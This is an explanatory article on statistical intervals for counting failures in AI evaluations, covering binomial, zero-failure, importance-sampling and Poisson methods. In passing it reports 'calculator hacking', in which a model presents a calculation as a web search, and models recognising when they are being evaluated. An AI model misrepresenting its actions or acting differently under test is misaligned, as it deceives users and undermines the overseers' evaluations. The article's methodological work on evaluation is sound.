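# Confidence intervals for counts of failures in AI evaluations

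## Failure counts and what a confidence interval says about them

In many AI evaluations, an evaluator gives a model a set of inputs and counts how many attempts end in failure, such as a wrong answer, a harmful reply or a forbidden action. The count depends partly on chance, because a language model usually samples its words from a probability distribution and because the evaluator could have chosen other inputs. A confidence interval is a range, computed from the data, that indicates how far chance could have moved the result. How wide it should be depends on what the evaluator wants to learn about, which evaluators do not always state.

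### Trials, failures and a constructed example

A *prompt* is the input to the model and a *response* is its output. For an agent, a system that takes many steps with tools, the response is the whole run. A *trial* is one attempt at one prompt. A *judge*, which may be a classifier, another language model or a person, decides whether the response meets the evaluation's criterion for being wrong, harmful or otherwise worth flagging. If it does, the trial is a *failure*. Judges make mistakes, which matter a good deal when failures are rare, but the basic ideas are easier to follow if we assume every verdict is correct.

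The *failure rate* is the probability that a trial fails. Evaluators estimate it by dividing failures by trials. *Exposure* is the amount of opportunity for failure behind a count, and can be measured in trials, hours of operation or turns of conversation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, reports misbehaviour per 100,000 turns. In the GPT-5.4 traffic studied, the rate of "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a browser tool as a calculator and presents this as a search, was 35.2 per 100,000 turns. A count means little without its exposure, because forty failures in 2,000 trials give an estimated failure rate a thousand times higher than forty in two million.

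The running example uses invented data. An evaluator has 200 prompts and samples ten responses to each, 2,000 in all. The judge flags 40 responses as failures, so the estimated failure rate is 40/2,000, or 2%. The failures fall on ten prompts, with counts of 10, 8, 5, 5, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1.

| Failures out of 10 responses | Number of prompts | Failures contributed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 |
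| 8 | 1 | 8 |
| 5 | 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 190 | 0 |
| Total | 200 | 40 |

Two prompts account for 18 of the 40 failures. The model failed at least once on 5% of the prompts, which is a different quantity from the 2% failure rate. The 5% is also a poor guide to the share of prompts on which the model can ever fail, because if the model fails on a prompt once in a hundred tries, all ten responses will pass about 90% of the time. Ye (2026) makes the corresponding point about solved problems in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*. Repeated runs give a useful lower bound on the share of problems with any chance of success, but the upper bound stays close to 100% as long as some problems remain unsolved. The same mathematics applies to failures, so the table doesn't rule out that the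 model would occasionally fail on all 200 prompts.

### Standard error, coverage and credible intervals

If the evaluator ran the whole test again, the count might be 36 or 45, even though the model had not changed. Statisticians call this *sampling variation* and measure it by the *standard error*, which is the standard deviation of the estimate over many repetitions of the test.

An evaluator normally runs the experiment once, and so has to estimate the standard error from the spread inside the data. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide to evaluation statistics written at Anthropic, gives the usual recipe for questions that enter the test independently of one another. With a score sᵢ on each of n questions,

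standard error = √(variance of the sᵢ / n),

and a 95% confidence interval is the average score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, which has 95% of its probability within that many standard deviations of the centre. The recipe leans on the central limit theorem, the result that averages of many independent scores are approximately normal, and so it needs a large number of questions.

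The 95% in a 95% confidence interval describes the method used to compute it. If an evaluation were repeated many times, the true failure rate would stay the same, but the estimate and its interval would vary. *Coverage* is the share of those repetitions in which the interval contains the true rate, and for a 95% interval it should be 95%. Any single interval either contains the true rate or does not, and the evaluator cannot tell which. A method's actual coverage can differ from its stated level. If nominal 95% intervals contain the true rate in only 80% of repetitions, they are too narrow, even if the arithmetic is correct.

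Charts often show a bar of one standard error on either side of the score. Arawjo points out in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* that such a bar has only about 68% coverage, and viewers tend to read it as near certainty. Roughly doubling the bar's width turns it into a 95% interval.

A 95% Bayesian *credible interval* contains the true value with 95% probability, and many readers mistakenly interpret a 95% confidence interval the same way. A Bayesian analyst starts from a prior distribution, which states how plausible each failure rate was before the test, and updates it with the observed counts to get a posterior distribution. A 95% credible interval is a range that holds 95% of the posterior's probability, so it depends on the prior as well as on the data. Arawjo considers the distinction between the two kinds of interval largely irrelevant to practical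 decisions, since they usually converge on the same numbers in large data sets. That is fair for a benchmark with thousands of questions and a score near 70%, but in safety testing an evaluator may see two failures or none, and the prior can then move the upper end of the interval noticeably. Evaluators can still check a Bayesian interval's coverage by simulation, and Arawjo's software package does so.

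### The prompts tested and the population behind them

Coverage refers to repeated experiments, so it has no definite meaning until someone says what changes between repetitions. In the running example, the evaluator could repeat the experiment by sampling ten new responses to each of the same 200 prompts, or by collecting 200 new prompts of the same kind and sampling responses to those.

Write pᵢ for the probability that the model fails on prompt i. With the same prompts, the pᵢ stay fixed, and the evaluator is estimating the *fixed-set target*, the average failure rate on exactly the prompts in the test:

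(p₁ + p₂ + … + p₂₀₀) / 200.

With new prompts, the pᵢ change too. The evaluator is then estimating the *population target*, the average of p over a wider population of prompts from which the 200 are treated as a sample. The estimate is 2% for either target, but the uncertainty differs. If a new set had a harmless prompt in place of the one that failed ten times out of ten, the count would drop from 40 to 30 and the estimated rate to 1.5%. A rerun on the old set would be very unlikely to produce that change, because the same prompt would still be there and would presumably keep failing.

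In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), which is built around this distinction. The report separates *benchmark accuracy*, performance on a fixed benchmark, from *generalized accuracy*, performance on all potential test items similar to the ones included. When every wrong answer counts as a failure, accuracy is one minus the failure rate, so benchmark accuracy corresponds to the fixed-set target and generalized accuracy to the population target.

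NIST's overview, *New Report*, illustrates the difference between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy with GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they account for the selection of the questions. Some pairs of models may therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. An evaluator could then say that one model did better on this test, but could not say with the same confidence that it would do better on another test of the same kind. The simple formula, which divides the standard deviation of the question results by √n, gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but unnecessarily wide ones for benchmark accuracy. The report also uses mixed models to obtain narrower intervals for generalized accuracy, which requires more assumptions.

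Miller argues for the population target. He asks the reader to suppose that the questions came at random from an unseen "super-population", and writes the score on each question as

sᵢ = xᵢ + εᵢ,

where xᵢ is the average score the model would get on question i over endless attempts and εᵢ is the luck of the particular attempt. Under this supposition an evaluator can learn about the skill behind the score. The companion post, Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), calls the population a "question universe" and explains the attraction: if somebody built a new test with the same spread of difficulty, the original conclusions should generally hold.

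This is the wrong aim for some uses. Ye lists three: reports on a fixed, published benchmark, comparisons of two models on the same problems, and audits of a fixed collection such as an item bank. A repeat of any of these would use the same problems, so the differences between problems are not sampling noise. In Ye's extreme case, a model always succeeds on half the problems and never on the other half. Every rerun gives exactly 50%, so the estimate for the fixed set has no sampling error, but a fresh draw of problems could give 45% or 55%.

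Confusing the targets can make an interval much too narrow or much too wide. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. They found that an interval that treats all the runs as independent trials was about half as wide as it should be for new problems and about twice as wide for the fixed set.

The population target also has a weakness, because the population may not exist in any useful sense. Miller describes it as hypothetical and infinite. Zhou and colleagues used the most recent public problems from the programming site LeetCode, effectively a census of one period, and they call the population reading of their results an idealisation. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that only 17.1% used random sampling for any of their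 items, and 7.0% used it exclusively. For most of the others, an interval for the population target describes prompts "like these", and no formula can determine which prompts are similar enough to count.

Random sampling is possible when the population is a finite list. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (Wu, Nair and Candès, 2026) treats a full benchmark suite as the population. The model answers only some of the questions, chosen by a sampling rule that keeps the interval valid in large samples. The interval is for accuracy on the whole suite, including the questions the model wasn't asked. This inference from sample to suite relies on a procedure the evaluator controls, but a claim about questions outside the suite would still need the looser assumption.

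### Deployment traffic as a third target

Developers and regulators often want to know how frequently a model will fail in real use. That rate is an average over the conversations users will have, with each kind of request weighted by how often it occurs. The fixed-set target and the population target can both be far from this rate.

Prompts in safety tests are usually chosen to be difficult. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), the safety document for a family of voice models, describes test sets built around cases that earlier models handled badly, and warns that the results do not reflect rates in real usage. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* gives the same warning about its mental-health and emotional-reliance tests. The gap between the test rate and the rate in real usage depends on how common the difficult requests are. In the running example, the ten prompts with failures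 produced 40 failures in 100 responses. Suppose that requests like those ten make up one in 10,000 real messages and that the model never fails on anything else. The deployment rate would then be 4 per 100,000, compared with 2,000 per 100,000 on the test. A larger test with the same mix of prompts would only estimate the 2,000 more precisely.

The pᵢ themselves may also differ between test and use, because models can often recognise a test. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 classified real traffic as an evaluation 5.4% of the time, and traditional evaluations almost 100% of the time. The model can therefore tell the two apart when asked, but these figures don't measure how much its failure rate changes as a result, and an interval computed from test data alone cannot account for that change.

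To forecast how often a new model will fail after release, Williams and colleagues at OpenAI take past conversations with real users, remove identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next response. OpenAI reports that the forecasts had a median error of a factor of 1.5 across several GPT-5-series releases, which is good for behaviours this rare. In the worst forecast for GPT-5.4, the simulation put calculator hacking at 1.7 per 100,000, about a twentieth of the rate after release. Williams and colleagues attribute most of that error to differences between the simulated environment and the live product. More simulated conversations would have narrowed a confidence interval around 1.7 without moving it towards the true rate.

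The method also covers only conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve models, and it leaves out enterprise traffic, API traffic and conversations with attached files. People may use a new model differently from the old one. OpenAI does not expect the approach to measure behaviours rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. It also acknowledges that outside evaluators generally cannot get the private conversations. When OpenAI used WildChat, a public collection of chats, instead, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

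### How often evaluations report uncertainty

Most published benchmarks have not reported uncertainty. The review by Bean and colleagues started from 46,114 papers at six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing, and 29 expert reviewers examined the 445 that introduced or substantially changed a language-model benchmark. Only 16.0% of those used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The papers date from 2018 to 2024, so the figure is weak evidence about practice since Miller's guide appeared, and it leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. On 46 papers that two reviewers read, their agreement across all the questions was moderate, with a kappa of 0.52 (1 is perfect agreement).

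*Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar finding from a narrower survey of evaluations of fairness in hiring. Of 28 reports of results on a set of common metrics, 21 gave a single number with no measure of variability.

Arawjo finds that when AI companies print error bars, the bars mostly show standard errors and often lack a clear label. The only report he came across that used 95% confidence intervals as error bars was from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete. Developers sometimes report the result of a statistical test without the figures behind it. In the GPT-Live card, OpenAI describes a fall in the emotional-reliance score from 0.88 to 0.82 as not statistically significant, but gives neither the number of prompts nor an interval for either score.

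## Binomial intervals for a failure rate, including zero failures

The simplest model of a failure count assumes that the trials are independent and that each one fails with the same probability p. The running example does not satisfy this, because ten responses to the same prompt tend to fail together, but more realistic models start from the same place. Under these assumptions the number of failures X in n trials follows the *binomial distribution*:

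P(X = x) = C(n, x) pˣ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˣ,

where C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose which x of the n trials fail. The estimated failure rate is p̂ = x/n, and its standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). That formula contains p, which the evaluator doesn't know, and much of the difference between the common intervals comes from what they put in its place.

### Four intervals

The *Wald interval* is the one in most textbooks. It replaces the unknown p in the standard error with the estimate:

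p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

The Wald interval works when the binomial distribution is close to a normal curve and p̂ is close enough to p for the standard error to be about right. Neither condition holds when failures are few. For one failure in 50 trials, the interval runs from −1.9% to 5.9%. An evaluator can cut off the impossible negative part, but the upper end is also wrong. The interval excludes a failure rate of 8%, but the data hardly rule that rate out, since it would produce one failure or none about 8% of the time.

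The *Wilson interval* keeps p in the standard error. It collects every value of p for which the estimate lies within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error computed from that same p:

|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n).

Statisticians call this inverting a test, since the interval consists of the values that a test (here the *score test*) would not reject. Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in p, and its two roots are the ends of the interval. With z = 1.96 they are

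(x + z²/2)/(n + z²) ± (z/(n + z²)) √(n p̂(1 − p̂) + z²/4).

Because z² is about 3.84, the centre of the Wilson interval is roughly the failure rate after adding two failures and two passes to the data. One failure in 50 gives a centre of 5.4% and an interval from 0.4% to 10.5%. The interval always stays between 0 and 100%.

The *Clopper-Pearson interval* uses exact binomial probabilities. Its lower end is the value of p at which x or more failures would have a probability of 2.5%, and its upper end is the value at which x or fewer would have that probability. For one failure in 50 the two equations are

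1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰ = 0.025 and (1 − p)⁵⁰ + 50p(1 − p)⁴⁹ = 0.025,

with solutions 0.05% and 10.6%. Coverage is at least 95% for every n and every p, which none of the other intervals here can guarantee. The price is width. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, call the method "wastefully conservative" and advise against it unless the user insists on the guarantee. A developer who has promised a regulator that a failure rate is below some limit may have good reason to insist.

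The fourth interval is Bayesian. The usual prior for a failure rate is a *beta distribution*, Beta(a, b), which carries about as much information as an earlier test with a failures and b passes. After x failures in n trials, the posterior is Beta(a + x, b + n − x), and the 95% credible interval runs from its 2.5th to its 97.5th percentile. With a = b = 1, the prior is uniform, meaning all failure rates are equally plausible. The *Jeffreys prior* has a = b = ½ and puts more weight on rates near 0 and 100%. The lower end of the Clopper-Pearson interval is the 2.5th percentile of Beta(x, n − x + 1), and the upper end is the 97.5th percentile of Beta(x + 1, n − x). The Jeffreys posterior lies between these two distributions.

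| Interval | 1 failure in 50 | 40 failures in 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | −1.9% to 5.9% | 1.39% to 2.61% |
| Wilson | 0.4% to 10.5% | 1.47% to 2.71% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.05% to 10.6% | 1.43% to 2.71% |
| Beta, uniform prior | 0.5% to 10.4% | 1.47% to 2.71% |
| Beta, Jeffreys prior | 0.2% to 9.0% | 1.45% to 2.68% |

In the running example, with 40 failures, the choice of method moves each end of the interval by at most about a tenth of a percentage point. With one failure, the choice among methods other than Wald changes the lower end by a factor of ten.

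Some recent benchmarks report Wilson intervals. *LatentMD* (Lee and Kang, 2026) tests whether language models close their code blocks correctly when writing Markdown, a plain-text document format, and its released scoring tool prints a Wilson interval with every failure rate. Under one instruction, several models failed on all 180 prompts in a cell of the design. The Wilson interval for that result is 97.9% to 100%, whereas the Wald interval would have zero width.

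### Why coverage jumps as n and p change

Adding trials can make the Wald interval's coverage worse. Brown and colleagues computed the exact coverage of the nominal 95% interval for a true rate of 0.5%. It climbs to 94.5% at 591 trials and drops to 79.2% at 592, then recovers to 94.8% at 953 and falls to 85.2% at 954.

Coverage drops abruptly because a count has to be a whole number. When failures are rare, only a few counts are likely, and each gives one interval that either contains the true rate or does not. With one failure, the upper end of the Wald interval is just above the true rate of 0.5% at 591 trials and just below it at 592. Exactly one failure occurs about 15% of the time at this sample size, so coverage falls by about 15 percentage points. The drop at 954 trials occurs because the interval for two failures no longer reaches 0.5%.

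Coverage jumps in the same way when n stays fixed and p changes. With 100 trials, coverage is 95.2% at a true rate of 10.6% but 91.1% at 10.7%. The jumps also occur at higher rates. At a true rate of 50%, Brown and colleagues report 95.1% coverage with 17 trials and 91.9% with 40.

Textbooks usually attach a condition to the Wald interval, such as at least five expected failures and five expected passes. Brown and colleagues show that coverage can still fall to about 87% when this condition holds, even with very large n. Users also can't check such a condition properly, because the expected numbers depend on the unknown p. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2002) reach the same conclusion about the Wald interval by theoretical approximation in a companion paper, *Confidence Intervals for a binomial proportion and asymptotic expansions*.

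The coverage of any interval computed from a count alone oscillates as the true rate changes. The Wilson interval's coverage oscillates less, and in large samples it stays above roughly 93% once at least five failures are expected. But it can drop when the true rate is very close to zero, which matters for safety tests. When the expected number of failures is just under 0.18, even one failure produces a Wilson interval that lies entirely above the true rate. This happens about 16% of the time, so coverage falls to 83.8%. Brown and colleagues fix this by reducing the lower end of the interval for the smallest counts. For one failure, the new lower end is 0.051/n, or 0.1% in the example with 50 trials, instead of 0.4%.

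"Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion" (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) recommends the Wilson or the Jeffreys interval for 40 trials or fewer. For more than 40, it prefers the Agresti-Coull interval, which puts Wilson's centre into the Wald formula, because it is the easiest to remember and has good coverage. This advice is for failure rates in general and suits rare failures less well. For one failure in 50, the 95% Agresti-Coull interval starts at −0.6%, so an evaluator with software gains nothing by choosing it over Wilson.

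### The dispute over the normal approximation

The Wald interval is Miller's recipe applied to pass-or-fail scores. The recipe uses the normal approximation for any evaluation with many questions. It works for any scores with finite variance, including fractional ones, which the binomial methods can't handle. Miller also extends it to related questions and to differences between two models. This flexibility is a considerable advantage for someone who reports many kinds of benchmarks.

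In *Position*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue against using the normal approximation for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred questions. Such evaluations are common, because difficult questions with expert answers are expensive to write and large benchmarks are often split into small sub-tasks. In a tool-use benchmark with 20 questions, some normal intervals extended outside the range from 0 to 1, and others had zero width.

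They also simulated evaluations with known true success rates. They drew 100 true rates from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, and for each one generated 200 data sets at each of four sizes: 3, 10, 30 and 100 independent questions. They repeated this set of 80,000 simulated evaluations with five random seeds. On every data set they computed several kinds of interval at 100 nominal levels between 80% and 99.5%, and counted how often each contained the true rate.

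At 100 questions, the nominal 95% normal interval had 92.5% coverage, so it missed the true rate 7.5% of the time instead of 5%. Its coverage was worse at the smaller sizes. Bootstrap intervals, which are computed by resampling the data, also had coverage below the nominal level. The Wilson interval and the Bayesian interval with a uniform prior stayed close to the nominal level at all four sizes, while the Clopper-Pearson interval was too wide. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson or the Bayesian interval.

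The design favours the Bayesian interval, because a credible interval has exactly the right coverage on average whenever the true rates come from the prior it assumes. Bowyer and colleagues therefore ran further simulations in which models performed mostly well or mostly badly while the interval still assumed a uniform prior. Its coverage generally remained at least as good as that of the normal interval. The Wilson interval doesn't assume a prior, but its good average coverage was also calculated over uniformly distributed rates.

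That average also makes the Wald interval look better than it is for rare failures, because only one in fifty of the simulated models would have had a failure rate below 2%. With 50 trials and a true failure rate of 2%, the Wald interval contains the true rate about 64% of the time, mostly because 36% of such tests produce no failures and therefore an interval of zero width.

Bowyer and colleagues argue that the alternatives to the normal approximation are as easy to compute, perform no worse in large samples and much better in small ones. They accept that the approximation usually suffices when its assumptions hold, but they decline to name a sample size above which it is safe because that depends too much on the context.

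The accuracy of the normal approximation for a failure rate depends more on the number of failures than on the number of trials. In any test with 14 or more trials, a count of one, two or three failures puts the lower end of the Wald interval below zero. One failure in 2,000 trials gives a Wald interval of −0.05% to 0.15%, while the Wilson interval is 0.01% to 0.28%. So even with far more than a few hundred trials, the normal approximation can put the upper end at about half of Wilson's. With the running example's 40 failures, Miller's formula is adequate if the trials are independent. An evaluator who always uses Wilson doesn't have to decide whether there are enough failures for Miller's formula.

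### Zero failures

Suppose the evaluator in the running example had seen no failures in 2,000 trials. The estimated failure rate would be 0% and the Wald interval would be a single point at zero. But a model that fails once in 10,000 trials would usually produce the same result, so the data can only give an upper bound on the failure rate.

If the failure rate is p, the probability that n independent trials all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. A 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability is 5%, since any higher rate would make a clean test even less likely. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

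upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. The equation therefore becomes −np ≈ −3, or p ≈ 3/n, which is called the *rule of three*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) give the rule for samples above 30 in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, and advise surgeons to remember it when they read about a complication rate of zero. With 30 trials, the exact bound is 9.5% and the rule gives 10%. With 2,000 trials, both are 0.15%.

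The Clopper-Pearson interval gives a higher bound from the same data, because a two-sided 95% interval allows only 2.5% error on each side. Its upper end is 1 − 0.025^(1/n), or about 3.7/n, which is 0.18% for 2,000 trials. The smaller bound, 3/n, suits an evaluator who planned from the start to report only an upper limit. An evaluator who normally reports two-sided intervals should keep to 3.7/n when the count is zero. Switching to 3/n only for zero counts lowers the coverage of the whole procedure to about 94% for true rates just above 3/n.

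*When Empathy Misses the Goal* (Ariel and Laban, 2026) measured how often 18 language models reassure a user without giving the practical help the user asked for. On the 130 scenarios designed to provoke this, the best model had a failure rate of 0.0%. If the scenarios count as independent trials, the 95% upper bound on that model's failure rate is 2.3% for a one-sided interval and 2.8% for a two-sided one. The model may well be very reliable, but the result is also consistent with one failure in every 50 such conversations.

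The rule of three also gives the number of trials needed to support a claim about a failure rate. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, an evaluator needs about 30,000 trials without a failure, and for 1 in a million, about three million. These are minimum figures, and a model that meets the limit can easily fail the test. If the true rate is 1 in 20,000, half the limit, the chance of 30,000 trials without a failure is only 22%. The trials must also be independent, and repeated responses to the same few prompts provide less evidence than the same number of independent trials.

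Combining several rule-of-three bounds compounds their pessimism, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns, so upper bounds cannot be combined the way estimates can. If the 2,000 clean trials consist of 200 in each of ten categories of request, the bound for each category is 1.5%. The average of the ten bounds is then also 1.5%, ten times the bound for all the trials together. Any one category could have a failure rate near 1.5%, but if all ten did, seeing no failures would be extremely unlikely.

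### What the prior contributes

Statisticians use both the uniform and Jeffreys priors as *noninformative* priors, which are supposed to have little influence on the conclusion. The two lead to nearly the same interval with 40 failures, but they differ noticeably when there are none. After zero failures in 2,000 trials, the 95th percentile of the posterior is 0.15% under the uniform prior, in line with the rule of three, and 0.10% under the Jeffreys prior.

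*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) studies this sensitivity with a medical example. Radiologists have long used a contrast agent that causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new agent has caused none in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%, which is twelve times the known risk of the old agent. Noninformative priors of the form Beta(*a*, *a*), with *a* between 0 and 1, produce posterior 95th percentiles from almost zero to 1.8%. These priors also put half their probability on a reaction rate above 50%, which no doctor would consider plausible.

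Winkler and colleagues prefer a prior based on what people knew beforehand. Its mean is the old agent's rate of 0.15%, and it gives a 95% chance that the new agent's rate is below 0.75%. This prior is Beta(0.042, 27.96), which carries about as much information as a sample of 28 patients. After the 167 clean cases, the 95th percentile is 0.11%, a sixteenth of the rule-of-three bound. When they kept the mean fixed and varied the prior's strength from 1 patient to 5,000, the 95th percentile changed a good deal but never exceeded 0.4%.

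An evaluator could build a prior from an earlier version of a model in the same way. The low upper bound would then depend on the assumption that the new version resembles the old one, which is often what the test is meant to check. A reader who doubts that assumption can't rely on the bound, so the evaluator should report the prior and give the rule-of-three figure beside it.

Winkler and colleagues also object to calling a high upper bound cautious. The newborn daughter of one of them was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme that had recorded about 13,000 correct negatives. The disorder affects about one baby in 250,000. To work out the probability that she had it, the family needed the test's false-positive rate. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/13,000, and treating that bound as the actual rate gives a probability of about 2% that she was ill. Winkler and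 colleagues' own prior gives a posterior average of 1 in 14,000 for the false-positive rate, which raises the probability of illness to about 5%. The "conservative" bound therefore made the illness look less likely, which is the less cautious conclusion. For further calculations, the whole posterior distribution, or its average, is usually a better input than an upper bound.

### Stopping at the first failure

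The rule of three assumes that the evaluator chose the number of trials in advance. Red-teamers, who try to provoke failures, may instead continue until one occurs. If the first failure comes after n clean trials, the bound 3/n is still valid. It falls below the true failure rate p only if the clean run lasts longer than 3/p trials, and the probability of that is (1 − p)^(3/p), which is about e⁻³, or 5%.

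The simulation in Decision Science News' *Another rule of three, this one in statistics* confirms this. It used true rates of 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.3%, with 10,000 repetitions of each, and the bound held about 95% of the time. When the simulated tester stopped halfway to the first failure, the bound held more than 99.7% of the time. Stopping earlier gives a higher bound, which would be too low only if the first failure took more than 6/p trials, where p is the true rate. No real tester could stop this way, since it requires knowing when the first failure will come.

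The stopping rule changes the bound for a given set of results. For one failure in 1,000 trials, the exact one-sided upper bound is 0.47% if the evaluator planned to run 1,000 trials, but 0.30% if the evaluator planned to stop at the first failure and it came on trial 1,000. The bounds differ because the two plans differ in which other results would have counted as equally good or better. A Bayesian posterior is the same under both plans, because the probability of the observed sequence depends on the failure rate in the same way.

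Choosing which run to report after seeing the results makes the bound less reliable than either plan does. If a team makes ten runs, stopping each at its first failure, and reports only the longest streak without a failure, its 3/n bound holds in about 60% of cases (0.95¹⁰) instead of 95%. The report should therefore state how the team decided when to stop and how many runs it made.

### Importance sampling for rarer failures

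Ordinary sampling requires a very large number of trials when the failure rate is low. Estimating a rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error one-tenth of that rate takes about ten million trials, nearly all of which pass and add little information. *Importance sampling* reduces the number of trials by testing failure-prone inputs more often and correcting the estimate for this oversampling.

Let P be the distribution of inputs the evaluator cares about and Q a different distribution that favours inputs likely to fail. The evaluator draws N inputs from Q, records f = 1 for a failure and f = 0 otherwise, and weights each result by how much more or less likely the input was under P:

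estimated failure rate = (1/N) Σ f(Zᵢ) P(Zᵢ)/Q(Zᵢ).

Suppose there are 100,000 equally likely inputs and the model always fails on 100 of them, a failure rate of 0.1%. An evaluator who suspects those 100 could take half the draws from them and half from the full list. About half the trials would then fail, but each failure would count as about 1/500 to correct for the oversampling, so the estimate would still centre on 0.1%. Its variance would be about a thousandth of that from ordinary sampling with the same number of trials. Taking half the draws from the full list protects against a wrong suspicion, because failures on other inputs can still turn up, and each would count as two.

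In practice the evaluator has to find the failure-prone inputs first. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) do this for school mathematics problems in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* ("five nines" means 99.999% accuracy). They turned nine problems into templates with interchangeable names and numbers, each with around 100,000 versions. Their method starts by sampling all versions equally, then raises the probability of drawing the names and numbers that appear in failures. After ten rounds it mixes the resulting distribution with some of the original one and computes the weighted estimate with a 99% normal interval.

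The method works because failures were concentrated. In one template, 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, involved the fraction 2/7. Kim and colleagues counted a failure only when most of several responses to the same problem were wrong. This removes occasional slips and leaves the problems a model consistently gets wrong.

The reduction in evaluations varied widely. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model, sampling from the learned distribution took 156 times fewer evaluations than ordinary sampling to get an interval of the same width on one template, when each answer was a vote of 16 responses. With votes of four responses, the reduction on the same template was only 6%. On another template, where the same model failed 2.59% of the time, there was practically no reduction. In a more typical success, Qwen2.5-Math-7B failed 0.0614% of the time. Ordinary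 sampling would need about 16 million evaluations to bring the standard error down to a hundredth of that rate, and the learned distribution needed about one million.

The estimates distinguish models that look identical on an ordinary benchmark. On that template, gpt-oss-20b failed 0.0254% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite 0.0328%. Both rates are well above the 0.001% that five nines would require. Where Kim and colleagues found no failures, importance sampling didn't help because there were no failures to learn from. In those cases they reported the exact binomial bound for a million evaluations, 0.00053% at 99% confidence. That is low enough for five nines, but it comes from the same calculation as the rule of three, with 0.005 in place of 0.05.

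Three things limit how far these results generalize. To save computation, Kim and colleagues stored between 16 and 40 responses per problem and drew from them repeatedly, so the million evaluations were not all fresh trials. They checked coverage on 100 sets of samples and kept the settings where at least 98 of the 100 intervals contained the reference value. An interval with a true coverage of 97% would pass that check about 42% of the time, so some of the reported savings may come from intervals that are slightly too narrow. They also counted one evaluation per problem, regardless of how many responses went into the vote.

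The main difficulty in safety testing is defining the input space. A mathematics template has a known list of possible values and a correct answer that a program can check, but harmful requests have no such list, so an evaluator would have to define the distribution P before computing any weights. If neither the learned distribution nor the few draws from the original distribution cover a kind of input that causes failures, the estimate will be too low and its interval misleadingly narrow.

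## Poisson intervals for counts of events

The *Poisson distribution* is the usual model for counts of events that have no fixed number of trials. Many counts from agents and monitoring are of this kind, so the binomial distribution, which needs a fixed number of trials that each pass or fail, does not apply to them. An agent that works for a day may take several harmful actions in one run, and nobody can say how many opportunities it had to take them. A monitoring team may count incidents per hour, per run or per million tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes), and one hour can contain any number of incidents.

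### From rare failures to events over time

Suppose that an agent causes μ harmful events per hour on average. Divide the hour into n slices so short that two events almost never fall into the same one. If every slice has the same chance of an event, whatever happens in the others, the slices are independent trials with failure rate μ/n. The number of events in the hour is then binomial:

P(X = x) = C(n, x) (μ/n)ˣ (1 − μ/n)ⁿ⁻ˣ.

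As the slices get shorter, n grows and μ stays the same. C(n, x)/nˣ approaches 1/x!, because C(n, x) is n(n − 1)…(n − x + 1)/x! and each of the x factors on top is close to n. Of the remaining terms, (1 − μ/n)ⁿ approaches e^(−μ) and (1 − μ/n)⁻ˣ approaches 1. The limit is the Poisson distribution:

P(X = x) = e^(−μ) μˣ / x!.

The formula no longer includes the number of slices, so the evaluator doesn't have to specify the number of opportunities for failure. The same limit applies to n ordinary trials with failure probability p when n is large and p is small, with μ = np.

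Longer observation produces more events, so the model must include an exposure term. If λ is the rate per unit of exposure and T is the exposure, then μ = λT, and x events give an estimated rate of x/T. The derivation assumed that the rate is constant and that one event doesn't change the probability of another. The second assumption is doubtful for agents, since an agent whose first attempt fails may well try again.

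### Garwood's interval

The exact interval for a Poisson count, which the statistician Frank Garwood published in 1936, uses the Clopper-Pearson method with Poisson probabilities in place of binomial ones. Its two ends are values of μ, and both come from the *chi-square distribution*, the distribution of a sum of k squared independent standard normal variables, where k is the number of degrees of freedom:

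lower = ½ χ²(0.025; 2x) and upper = ½ χ²(0.975; 2x + 2).

Here χ²(q; k) is the value below which a chi-square variable with k degrees of freedom falls with probability q. The interval uses the chi-square distribution because counts are related to waiting times. A period contains x or more events exactly when the xth event arrives before the period ends. If events arrive at an average rate of one per unit of time, twice the wait for the xth event has a chi-square distribution with 2x degrees of freedom. If there are no events, the lower end is zero. Dividing both ends by T gives an interval for the rate.

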